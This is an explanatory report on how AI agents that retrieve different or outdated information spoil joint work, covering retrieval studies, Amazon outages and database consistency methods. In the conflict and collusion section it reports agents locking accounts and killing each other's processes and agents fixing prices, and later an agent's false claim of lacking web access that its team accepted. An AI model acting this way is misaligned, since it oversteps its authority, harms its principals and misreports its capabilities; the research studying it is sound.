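# Coordination failures among AI agents that act on different retrieved information

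## How AI agents come to hold different information

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. On its own, a language model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model writes down, such as a web search or a price change, and returns each result to the model as text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing.

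Agents increasingly work side by side. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on keeping such agents from interfering with each other, lists several coding products that start teams of agents and one system, Kimi Agent Swarm, that assigns up to a hundred to a single job. Outside programming, Reid and colleagues learned from conversations with companies that few deliberately connect their agents. But these companies have many agents working for different employees, and the agents interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

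AI agents that each act sensibly can still spoil each other's work if they have retrieved different information. Retrieval means fetching outside information, such as web pages, files, database records or stored memories, and adding it to the text a model reads before it answers or acts.

### How an agent forms its picture of the world

An agent's picture of the world is what it takes to be true at a given moment. Part of that picture comes from training. A model's training data end at a cut-off date, and what the model learned from them is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Context Lake* (Jiang, 2026), a position paper by an engineer whose employer is building a database for agents, points out that parameters hold statistical regularities, and that nobody can correct a single fact in them as they would a row in a table. A model that finished training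 in spring has no access to a summer price unless something retrieves it.

The rest of an agent's information comes from its context, which is all the text the model has available at one moment, including its instructions and earlier tool results. Each running copy of an agent has its own context. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: its context, the software around it and the underlying model. Agents behave alike when all three match. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

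Several steps determine which facts reach an agent's context. The agent first writes a search query, and its wording favours some pages over others. The search engine then ranks matching pages from its index, a stored copy of the web that it refreshes on its own schedule. If the agent opens only the first few results, it misses the information in the others.

An agent that opens the right page may still get outdated information, because its fetching tool may return a cached copy that it saved earlier. *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a blog post from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a disagreement between two AI assistants over a row limit in the chat program Slack. ChatGPT gave 201, which matched Slack's documentation. Claude gave 101, apparently after fetching the same documentation, and repeated that answer each time the writer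 switched models and had it look again. The writer's best explanation was that the cache held an old copy, in which case fetching the page again would have returned the same copy.

After retrieving a page, an agent may keep only part of it. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, newer versions let the model write code that filters a page before the text enters the context. This saves computation, but it also means that two agents with different tasks can open the same page and keep different parts of it.

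Once a result is in the context it normally stays there, and the world moves on. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that maintains a web shop's code. It reads a settings file in which free shipping starts at an order total of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, out of the agent's view. Asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no. The old file contents were still in its context, with no mark on them to show that they had expired. The paper's definition of a stale observation is exact. Let *o*ᵢ be the result an agent got at step *i* by reading a source *R*, and let *C*ⱼ be its context at a later step *j*. Then

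stale(*o*ᵢ, *j*) ⇔ *o*ᵢ ∈ *C*ⱼ and *o*ᵢ ≠ readⱼ(*R*)

A retrieved result is stale if it is still in the agent's context but reading the same source again now would return something else. Because this definition concerns one agent and one source, two agents can agree while holding the same stale figure, and agents that read different sources can disagree even when neither holds anything stale.

Some harnesses remove old tool results. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) examines a method that keeps the most recent results and replaces each older one with a placeholder that records which tool the agent called but not what it returned. In that paper, "stale" describes any result old enough to drop, whether or not it is still correct. An agent that read the relevant file may therefore have no trace of its contents after the result is removed.

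Many agents also keep memories, which are notes that software stores in one session and retrieves in another. In one example from *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents can tell when a memory is out of date, older notes imply that the user lives on a frosty coast. A later note describes the user sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the irrigation of agave and ocotillo, which are desert plants, but no note records a move. The memory system under test kept both the old and new notes but had no reliable way to decide which were still true. It could use the new evidence when a question left the user's location open, but became unreliable when the question assumed the user still lived on the coast.

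Finally, an agent may get its information from another agent's summary. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a summary that is accurate but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

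An agent can take into account only what is in its context, and it may keep working from an outdated picture of the world even after new information appears there. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test in which conditions change partway through a task, models often continued with their original plan and repeated the same tool calls after the change.

### Four causes of divergence

Divergence means that two agents hold incompatible or unequal information about a fact on which their joint result depends. It has four main causes:

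- Different sources: one agent takes a delivery date from the supplier's website, another from an email.
- Different retrieval times: one agent reads an account balance before a payment, another reads it after.
- Different selection or summary of the same source: two agents open one contract, and one keeps the price clause while the other keeps the penalty clause.
- Different readings of the same text: "40 units" means 40 items to one agent and 40 cartons to another.

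Agents that use different sources can cause harm even when all the sources are correct. Jiang imagines an online shop where a checkout agent looks at payment records and finds nothing odd. A second agent, using click records, notices that the buyer went straight to the checkout page without browsing, a weak sign of a stolen account. It records this in a system that the checkout agent cannot consult in time, so the shop ships a laptop to a thief.

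A short gap in timing is enough to leave two agents with different information. In tests reported in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a ticket and then rewrote it, while a second agent read the first version and passed the case on. Agents can also diverge after reading the same version of a record. *S-Bus* (2026) describes two such agents that each prepare a valid change. When the first agent saves, the second agent's copy becomes out of date, and the second agent's save then silently overwrites the first agent's change.

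Faster updates do not resolve differences in how agents interpret data. Jiang argues mostly for better-synchronised data but concedes that agents can hold identical data and still interpret them incompatibly. Each cause needs a different fix, and how often each occurs in practice has to be measured.

### Three agents and one stock figure

A retailer that sells a kettle might have three agents that use the number of kettles recorded in its warehouse database. The pricing agent discounts any product with more than 30 units in stock. The purchasing agent reorders a product when fewer than 15 units remain. The stock agent closes a product's page in the web shop when none are left.

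| Time | Event | Units in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The pricing agent reads the figure and schedules a discount email for 10:00 | 40 |
| 9:10 | The purchasing agent reads the figure and places no order | 40 |
| 9:20 | A hotel buys every kettle | 0 |
| 9:30 | The stock agent reads the figure and closes the product page | 0 |
| 10:00 | The discount email goes out | 0 |

Customers now get an offer for a kettle that they cannot buy, and no new kettles are on the way. Each agent correctly applied a reasonable rule to the number it had, which was 40 for pricing and purchasing and 0 for stock. This combination of actions would not have happened if all three had used the same number. If they had all acted on 0, the page would have closed, an order would have gone to the supplier and no email would have gone out. If they had all acted on 40, the page would have stayed open and the shop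 would have sold kettles it did not have, which is also a bad outcome even though the agents would have agreed.

This is a coordination failure, a bad joint result caused by how the actions of agents with compatible goals combine. Each of the three agents would have passed a test on its own. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* states the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025).

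### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents also fail in other ways, and more information does not help with all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who ought to compete.

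The kettle case is an example of miscoordination, since all three agents work for one retailer and none benefits from the confusion. The same report describes another example, an experiment with driving models. The researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The failure rate is a poor guide to present systems, because the models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting rules. But the experiment shows that training alone can give agents incompatible information, before they retrieve anything.

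Agents can come into conflict because their orders are incompatible, as well as because they lack information. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies took each other for saboteurs and began locking accounts and killing each other's processes. Not knowing about each other's orders made the conflict worse, and some runs ended in a truce once the agents worked out that their orders clashed, but no amount of shared information could have let all three orders succeed. To study collusion, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell an identical product. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. In this experiment, the agents needed good shared information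 to do harm.

Hammond and colleagues treat unequal information as a risk factor that can lead to miscoordination or conflict, depending on the agents' goals. They also think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating, except where time is short or messages are costly. The kettle case suggests a further exception, which their report touches on, where an agent doesn't notice that it has something to communicate. At 9:30 the stock agent had no reason to think that its figure of zero would surprise anyone.

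### What each agent knows and what the group knows

In the study of group knowledge, distributed knowledge is what a group would know if its members pooled everything they know. At 9:30 the pricing agent knows that a discount email is due at 10:00, and the stock agent knows that there are no kettles. Together, these facts imply that the retailer is about to advertise a product it cannot sell. This is distributed knowledge among the three agents, though none of them knows it alone. Pooling works better if stock counts include times, because "there were 40 kettles at 9:00" remains true and consistent with the later count of zero, even though "there are 40 kettles" was false by 9:30.

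A group does not always use the facts its members hold. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a group task in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong choice and facts held by single members reveal the right one. Anthropic ran such tests on groups of four agents, and with most of the models it tried, the group did far worse than a single agent that had all the facts.

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement comes close to achieving this when everyone in the room can see everyone else listening. Suppose instead that the stock agent messages the other two at 9:31 to tell them the kettles are gone, and both read the message. All three agents now know, but the purchasing agent cannot tell whether the pricing agent read the message in time to cancel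 the email, and the right number of kettles to order depends on whether the discount is still going ahead. A reply from the pricing agent would settle that question, but the pricing agent would not know whether its reply had arrived. Each further confirmation would raise the same doubt, and this regress has its own formal theory.

### When divergence does no harm

Many differences between agents never matter. If the purchasing agent reads 40 and the true number is 38, it places no order either way, because both numbers are above its threshold of 15. A wrong guess also does little damage if the agents can easily undo it, such as closing a page ten minutes late, but they can't recall an email sent to every customer. Some agents do not depend on each other at all. Jiang sets very strict requirements for shared data but exempts independent agents with separate contexts.

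Differences in what agents look at can be useful. Anthropic searched the same open-source programs for security flaws in two ways, once with agents that were each assigned a place to look and once with 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look. The assigned agents found 21 flaws and the forum group found 266, though the forum group had a much larger computing budget and a wider area to search. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work, so looking at different things did no harm and could turn up many more flaws.

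There are four main views of what to do about the cases that do cause harm. The first is that outdated copies are the problem, so every agent's copy of the facts should be kept current. The second is that agents whose actions must fit together need to know what the others know, as well as having current facts. The third is that a single agent should make each decision, so that the kettle's price, page and reorder come from one context. The fourth is that one shared source is the greater danger, because an error in it misleads every agent at once and leaves none able to notice. The retailer could combine these views by giving one agent charge of the kettle, making it read the stock figure again just before the email goes out, and still having someone count the shelves.

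## How often retrieved information differs, and what has gone wrong

Most measurements of how much AI systems differ in what they retrieve come from marketing research. Companies want to know whether AI search products will recommend them, so researchers put one question to several products, or to one product many times, and compare the results. These products search the web, read some pages and write an answer, which is roughly what an agent does when it looks something up. The studies mostly compare which pages or websites the products cite. Whether two answers agree on the facts matters more for coordination, but is harder to measure.

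### Different products, same question

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of items that two sets have in common by the number of different items in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets), and low values make the overlap seem a little smaller than it is. For example, if one agent opens pages 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another opens pages 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two pages out of six. The index is 2/6, or about 0.33, even though each agent opened half of the other's pages.

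*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources returned by Google's ordinary search results, its AI Overviews (summaries placed above those results) and its chatbot, Gemini. In December 2025, the researchers put 11,500 queries to all three and compared the exact pages for the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources.

| Average Jaccard index | All queries | Shopping keywords | Debate questions |
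|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Each product returned about nine pages per query, so an index of 0.18 means two lists shared two or three pages. The two AI products' lists overlapped least, although Google builds AI Overviews on a small Gemini model.

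Randomness explains only part of this. When the researchers ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, the index was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Two agents using the same product would therefore see somewhat different pages, and the difference would be much larger if they used different products.

Some differences between products remain however often an agent searches, because publishers can refuse to let Google use their pages in Gemini's answers. The 21 large publishers that did so, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, never appeared among Gemini's sources, although ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned every one of them for at least 20 queries.

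Products from other companies overlap with Google about as little. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 ranking questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". They compared websites instead of pages, which is a more lenient test because two pages from one site count as a match. Average overlap with Google's top ten was still only 4% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini, 13% for Claude and 15% for Perplexity.

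The products also cited pages of different ages. For questions about cars, the median page was 148 days old for Claude and 493 days old for Google, though the researchers could date only 61% of Claude's pages and 44% of Google's. Two agents that search at the same time can therefore retrieve information from different years.

### The same product, asked again

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent about 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. Across repeated runs of the same query, the median index by website was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Gemini almost never cited exactly the same set of sites twice.

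The web changes over nine days, so Sielinski also ran the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours. The citations still varied. Runnersworld.com, the site Gemini cited most, received between 5.3% and 7.7% of Gemini's citations. Saved copies of the cited pages were largely unchanged, so most of the variation came from the AI products.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They ran 32 German-language prompts on four products for about 45 days and found an average index between consecutive days of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic. When they repeated the same prompts within 24 hours, the index was 0.32 to 0.43, so nearly all of what looked like drift from one day to the next was already present within a single day.

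Over longer periods the drift is probably real. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, repeated their queries after about two months. The index was 0.45 for ordinary Google results and 0.18 for AI Overviews, far below the 0.66 that Grossman and colleagues measured for AI Overviews run twice at once, though on different queries. (It is a coincidence that 0.18 is also the overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary results.)

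### How much of this is disagreement about facts

Different pages can say the same thing, so low source overlap overstates how much retrieved information differs, and greatly so for settled facts. Kirsten and colleagues asked five AI search products for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. One product ran no searches, and the others cited between four and nine pages per question on average. Four of the five got every capital right, and the fifth, AI Overviews, made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. Agents that relied on these products would have agreed on almost every answer while reading quite different pages.

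The researchers also compared the topics covered in answers to a much larger set of ordinary queries. Coverage was similar for most products and stayed largely stable over two months, even as the links under AI Overviews changed. This is weaker evidence of agreement than the capitals test, because two answers can both cover a phone's release date but give different dates.

In a third, less reassuring test, Kirsten and colleagues took questions from real chatbot conversations that could only be answered with yes, no or something mixed, and asked each one twice, five minutes apart. With randomness turned down as far as each product allowed, the answer changed for between 9% of questions (GPT-4o with optional search) and 27% (Perplexity's Sonar). After a day the range was 10% to 28%, so again the longer wait added very little. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre,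 AI Overviews first correctly answered no, then answered yes five minutes later.

These rates include changes from "yes" to "mixed", and a language model did the labelling, so outright contradictions are probably rarer. But even low rates add up when a joint task depends on many facts. If two agents have a 9% chance of disagreeing on each of ten independent facts, the chance that they disagree on at least one is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Few tasks consist of ten questions as likely to get different answers as these, but a task with hundreds of easier lookups has the same problem.

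Recent events cause sharper disagreements. In the same study, the version of GPT-4o that could decide whether to search reported that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive, when he had just died. An agent that searched and an agent that relied on its training would have disagreed about whether he was alive. Searching can also introduce errors. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that was due to take place later that night. Only one of the several sources it cited supported this, and that was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

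*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) is the largest study of answers. In July 2026, it put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Each product got each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for 60,000 responses in total. An index comparing the items listed in two answers from the same product to the same question averaged 0.60, and the first item differed in 32% of pairs. Lists varied less for objective questions than for subjective ones.

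In 94% of comparisons, switching to another product changed the list more than asking the same product again. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it and always named the same three others. For 14 of the 200 questions, one product almost always led with an item that another product never listed.

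These differences can affect coordination even when no agent is wrong. Karnataka has more than three folk sports, and the study measured whether answers repeat, not whether they are correct. Two agents that must each pick one top item, such as a supplier to contact, will often pick different ones.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also scored how closely the lists in pairs of ChatGPT answers agreed in order, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs averaged 0.73 overall, and 0.82 when both answers used the same search query and cited the same websites. Judging by the visible sources, sharing them seems to remove some of the variation but leave most of it, which may limit how much agents would gain from reading the same pages.

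All of these studies concern the public web, and several used models that are now old. None covers agents that read a company's own files and databases, where the kettle retailer's stock figure would be. The best evidence on failures inside company systems comes from two outages at Amazon.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the cause was a clash between two automated programs applying plans of different ages. Both were conventional software, with no language model involved.

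The programs maintained DNS records, the directory entries that translate a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that the others could carry on if one failed. Two of them, one slow and one fast, caused the outage:

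1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan already in use. It was, and the Enactor began updating the records one by one.
2. It met unusually long delays and had to retry several records.
3. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans.
4. The fast Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it to every record and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
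5. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It did not repeat the check from step 1, whose result was by now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in use, every address disappeared from the record.
7. The loss of the active plan left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

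The result in step 1 was correct when the slow Enactor obtained it, but it became a stale observation while the Enactor was retrying, as the pricing agent's figure of 40 kettles did between 9:00 and 10:00. The clean-up rule was also reasonable, as long as no plan that old could still be in use. Comparing versions again at the moment of writing is a well-known remedy for this kind of fault.

Engineers restored the DNS information in a little over two and a half hours, but other services took until the following afternoon to recover, more than 14 hours after the outage began. A second mismatch caused part of that delay. New servers were going into service before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks sometimes failed on working machines. The system removed those machines from the directory, put them back when the next check succeeded, and removed others, until the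 checking system was overloaded. Engineers ended the worst of the disruption by turning off the automatic removals.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week. After critical press coverage, Amazon published an account saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice "that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. Amazon blamed the extent of the damage on its own systems, which had let one user's error spread further than it should have.

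The press account gives AI a larger role. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the *Financial Times*, that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that, according to the *Financial Times*, someone deleted a reference to such changes from the note before engineers were due to discuss it. Amazon replied that the newspaper's reporting was inaccurate and that the newspaper had already corrected some of its claims.

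The Mainstream's *Amazon tightens coding controls after outages linked to AI tools* passes on figures for two outages. One on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI coding tool Q was "a primary contributor". Another on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone released a change without approval. Amazon gave no date or loss figure for the wiki incident, but if only one incident involved AI, the wiki incident was most likely the 2 March outage.

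The two sides disagree about whether AI was a recurring factor, but neither disputes that an AI tool drew bad advice from an old wiki page and a person acted on it. This fault differs from the one at AWS because the tool's observation wasn't stale. The wiki itself was out of date, so reading it again would have returned the same text. The fourth view covers errors in a shared source.

### Why MAST does not measure factual divergence

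The programs that diverged in the AWS outage were not language models, and the wiki incident involved only one language-model agent. Writers often quote the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for figures on teams of such agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by reading records of agent teams working on benchmark tasks in seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures they found into 14 types in three categories.

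*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the most widely quoted figures, from an analysis of just over 200 records: 41.77% of failures were specification issues, 36.94% were inter-agent misalignment and 21.30% were task verification. Few of the failures classed as inter-agent misalignment involved agents with conflicting beliefs about the world, although the name suggests this.

| Type of failure in "inter-agent misalignment" | Share of all failures |
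|---|---|
| An agent's action does not match its own reasoning | 13.98% |
| An agent does not ask for clarification when it should | 11.65% |
| The conversation drifts away from the task | 7.15% |
| The conversation restarts for no good reason | 2.33% |
| An agent withholds information that another needs | 1.66% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 0.17% |

The largest type can happen to an agent working alone. Only the withholding of information clearly involves agents with unequal facts, and it accounts for 1.66% of failures, or about one in 60. The true rate of factual divergence could be higher, because an agent that fails to ask for clarification may also be relying on different facts from another agent, and the categories do not record this. The three categories add up to 100%, so these figures are shares of failures and do not measure how often a team of agents fails.

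Others who cite the work tend to leave out these limits. *ToMAS* (2026), which puts the full collection at 1,642 records, describes the category as failures to track other agents' "roles, knowledge, or intentions", but that description poorly fits an agent that contradicts its own reasoning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the type for withheld information "state desynchronization", which is a different problem. Hayes, in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, refers to "production failure traces", although the agents were working on benchmarks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from real deployments, but those concern runaway loops and overspent budgets.

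### Test runs with separate information

Experiments that deliberately give agents access to different information match this problem more closely. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents, tools and passwords and could reach the others only by message. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that ranged from legal work to customer service and contract negotiation. One of the study's four failure categories covers agents that act on wrong or outdated beliefs about what the other side has, or that file records that disagree when they should match.

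In one legal task, an agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report and a spreadsheet because nobody had provided them. Other agents had both files, but it had never contacted them. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Sometimes an agent received the right fact in a message but did not enter it in the record. In a security task, an agent named the correct computer in its written account but entered a decoy in the field for the machine to isolate.

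Wrong claims also spread between agents. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a typed command. The rest of the team accepted the claim and stopped trying. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent tested another agent's factual claim by fetching a document again or repeating a query.

The researchers designed these tasks to diagnose failures, so the tasks are better evidence of how failures happen than of how common they are in ordinary use. In some tasks the agents had competing interests, so a false statement could be a tactic instead of a mistake. The agents that filed matching records tended to compare wording before filing. One told its counterpart exactly which terms it was about to file, "so our two copies reconcile line by line".

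## First view: keep every agent's copy of the facts current

An agent's context contains many copies of facts stored elsewhere. The stock figure comes from a database row and the shipping threshold from a line in a file, and the originals keep changing. On the first view, the kettle retailer's trouble is that nobody kept the copies up to date. Databases and processors have the same problem, and engineers have spent decades working out how to manage it.

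Several groups of researchers argued for this view in 2026. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, point out that agents with one shared store can overwrite each other or read old versions, while separate stores diverge unless something synchronises them. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give the example of one agent updating a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. They call this a distributed-systems problem and argue that better retrieval alone will not solve it.

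The best argument for this view is that it requires very little of the agents. The stock agent did not know that its figure would be new to the others, so a rule such as "tell your colleagues what they need to know" might not have helped. Software that records which agents have read the stock figure can respond when it changes, without relying on an agent to report the change. *CoAgent* says that the software around an agent must either trigger a new read or push a message about the change, because otherwise the agent's information stays out of date.

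### What each level of consistency lets the agents see

Large databases keep several copies of the same data, and some require those copies to match more closely than others. Suppose the retailer keeps a copy of its database in each of three cities, and each agent reads the nearest copy. At 9:20 the hotel's purchase sets the stock figure to 0. At 9:30 the stock agent reads the 0 and records in the database that the product page is closed. A minute later the pricing and purchasing agents each read the page status and then the stock figure.

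| Level | Guarantee | What each agent could read at 9:31 |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizable | Once a write has finished, every later read returns it or something newer | Page closed, 0 units |
| Causal | Anyone who sees a change also sees the changes it depended on | Page closed, 0 units; page open, 0 units; or page open, 40 units |
| Eventual | If changes stop, all copies end up the same | Any combination, including page closed, 40 units |

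A linearizable database behaves as if it had only one copy of the data. Each read or write appears to happen at a single instant between its start and its finish. Causal consistency preserves only the order of changes that depend on each other. The stock agent closed the page because of the 0, so no agent can see the closed page and afterwards read 40. But the pricing agent may still read 40 while the purchasing agent reads 0. Eventual consistency sets no deadline for the copies to agree, and an agent could even read 0 from one copy and then 40 from another.

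All three guarantees apply only within the database. The original kettle case had one database, and every agent got the right figure when it read. The pricing agent's figure of 40 went out of date later, while it was in the agent's context. Upgrading the database to the strictest level would not have prevented this, so the first view needs a second mechanism to keep the facts in each agent's context current.

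Yu and colleagues divide that job into deciding when and in what order one agent's writes become visible to the others, and deciding what an agent should do when it reads conflicting versions. Processor designers have precise rules for the order of reads and writes, but in March 2026 Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for the memory of a team of agents.

### Overlapping read and write groups

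A database with five copies doesn't have to update all five before it confirms a write. It can write to any three and read from any three. Because 3 + 3 is more than 5, the two groups always share at least one copy, so every reader reaches at least one that has the latest confirmed write. In general, with *N* copies, writes to *W* of them and reads from *R* of them, the groups overlap whenever

*R* + *W* > *N*

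The reader also needs version numbers to recognise the current copy. Suppose all five copies hold version 7 of the stock figure, which is 40 units. The hotel's purchase then updates copies A, B and C to version 8, which is 0 units. If the stock agent reads C, D and E, it gets 0 marked version 8 from C and 40 marked version 7 from D and E. It takes the 0 because version 8 is newer, whereas a majority vote would have wrongly chosen 40.

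This arrangement keeps working when any two copies are unreachable. Writing to all five and reading from one also satisfies the formula and makes reads faster, but then one broken copy blocks every write.

Overlap alone does not make a database linearizable. While the purchase is in progress, version 8 might have reached only copy A. One agent reads A, B and C and gets 0. Another agent then reads C, D and E and gets 40, although the first agent has already seen the newer figure. The first reader can prevent this by writing version 8 to a majority of the copies before it returns an answer. If several agents write at once and machines can fail, the copies also need a consensus procedure to agree on the order of the writes.

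### What a network split costs

The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, limits what any such arrangement can achieve. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency here means linearizability, and availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer. A partition is a network split in which messages between some machines get lost. The theorem states that during a partition no system can guarantee both consistency and availability.

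Suppose two machines have lost contact. The hotel's purchase reaches the first machine, which records that 0 are left. The stock agent then asks the second machine, which still holds 40 because it can't learn about the purchase. The second machine can either give a wrong answer or leave the agent without one until the network recovers. If there are five copies, split into groups of three and two, the larger group can keep working but the smaller one has to stop.

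Under the theorem, designers have to choose between consistency and availability only while the network is split. At other times a system can have both, though consistency still adds delay because copies have to check with each other before they answer. The common summary, "pick two of three", is misleading because designers cannot choose a network that never splits.

For agents, the choice should depend on the action. An agent can wait an hour for a confirmed stock figure before sending a discount email. An agent that reports how many kettles there were this morning can answer from an old copy, as long as it says what time the figure is from.

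### Checks at the moment of writing

Version numbers can also protect writes. An agent that has read version 7 of a record includes that version number when it saves, and the database rejects the save if the record has since reached version 8. This is called optimistic concurrency control because it lets everyone work without locks and checks for conflicts only at the end. The slow program in the AWS outage compared versions only at the start of its work.

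*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies the method to agents that edit the same code. In its system, every file has a version number that rises by one with each change. Before accepting an edit, the software compares everything the agent has read with the current files. If something has changed, the software returns the current text, a list of the differences and the names of any other changed files, so the agent can plan again without rereading everything. It also gives the agent a short reservation on the file, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's edits forever.

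The tools for such checks are already in wide use, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists several, including a standard condition in HTTP (the protocol that browsers and web servers use) and conditional writes in Amazon's DynamoDB. The paper treats which condition to check as the open question for agents. Suppose someone buys two kettles, and the stock falls from 40 to 38 before the discount email goes out. A check on one version number for the whole store would block the email after any change. A check on what the agent had read would also block it, because the stock figure changed. A check on the condition behind the decision, that more than 30 units are in stock, would let it go out. That last check is the most useful, but somebody has to write the condition down, which is easy for a threshold but hard when the decision is a judgement based on ten web pages.

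Agents strain these methods more than ordinary programs do, because a model can take minutes to produce its output. Sajjad Khan, in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, imagines an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. While it drafts, the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent still books 14 June, although no part of the software has malfunctioned. Khan calls this stale generation, which happens when one agent reads an item, another agent changes it, and the first agent then performs its write.

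Khan also measured how many extra tokens prevention uses. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and companies charge for. Locking a record while an agent worked on it multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking at the end added about 8% in one workload and otherwise made no clear difference. The models are now old, but the reason for the gap probably still applies. An agent that checks at the end repeats work only when there is a conflict.

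Old information often makes no difference to the result. Khan tested whether agents would have decided differently with the newer value. The share of decisions that changed ranged from 0% for an agent that produced its own independent work to 100% for one that assessed the work of others. Stopping every agent that has an outdated copy would therefore cause much needless repetition in some jobs and none in others.

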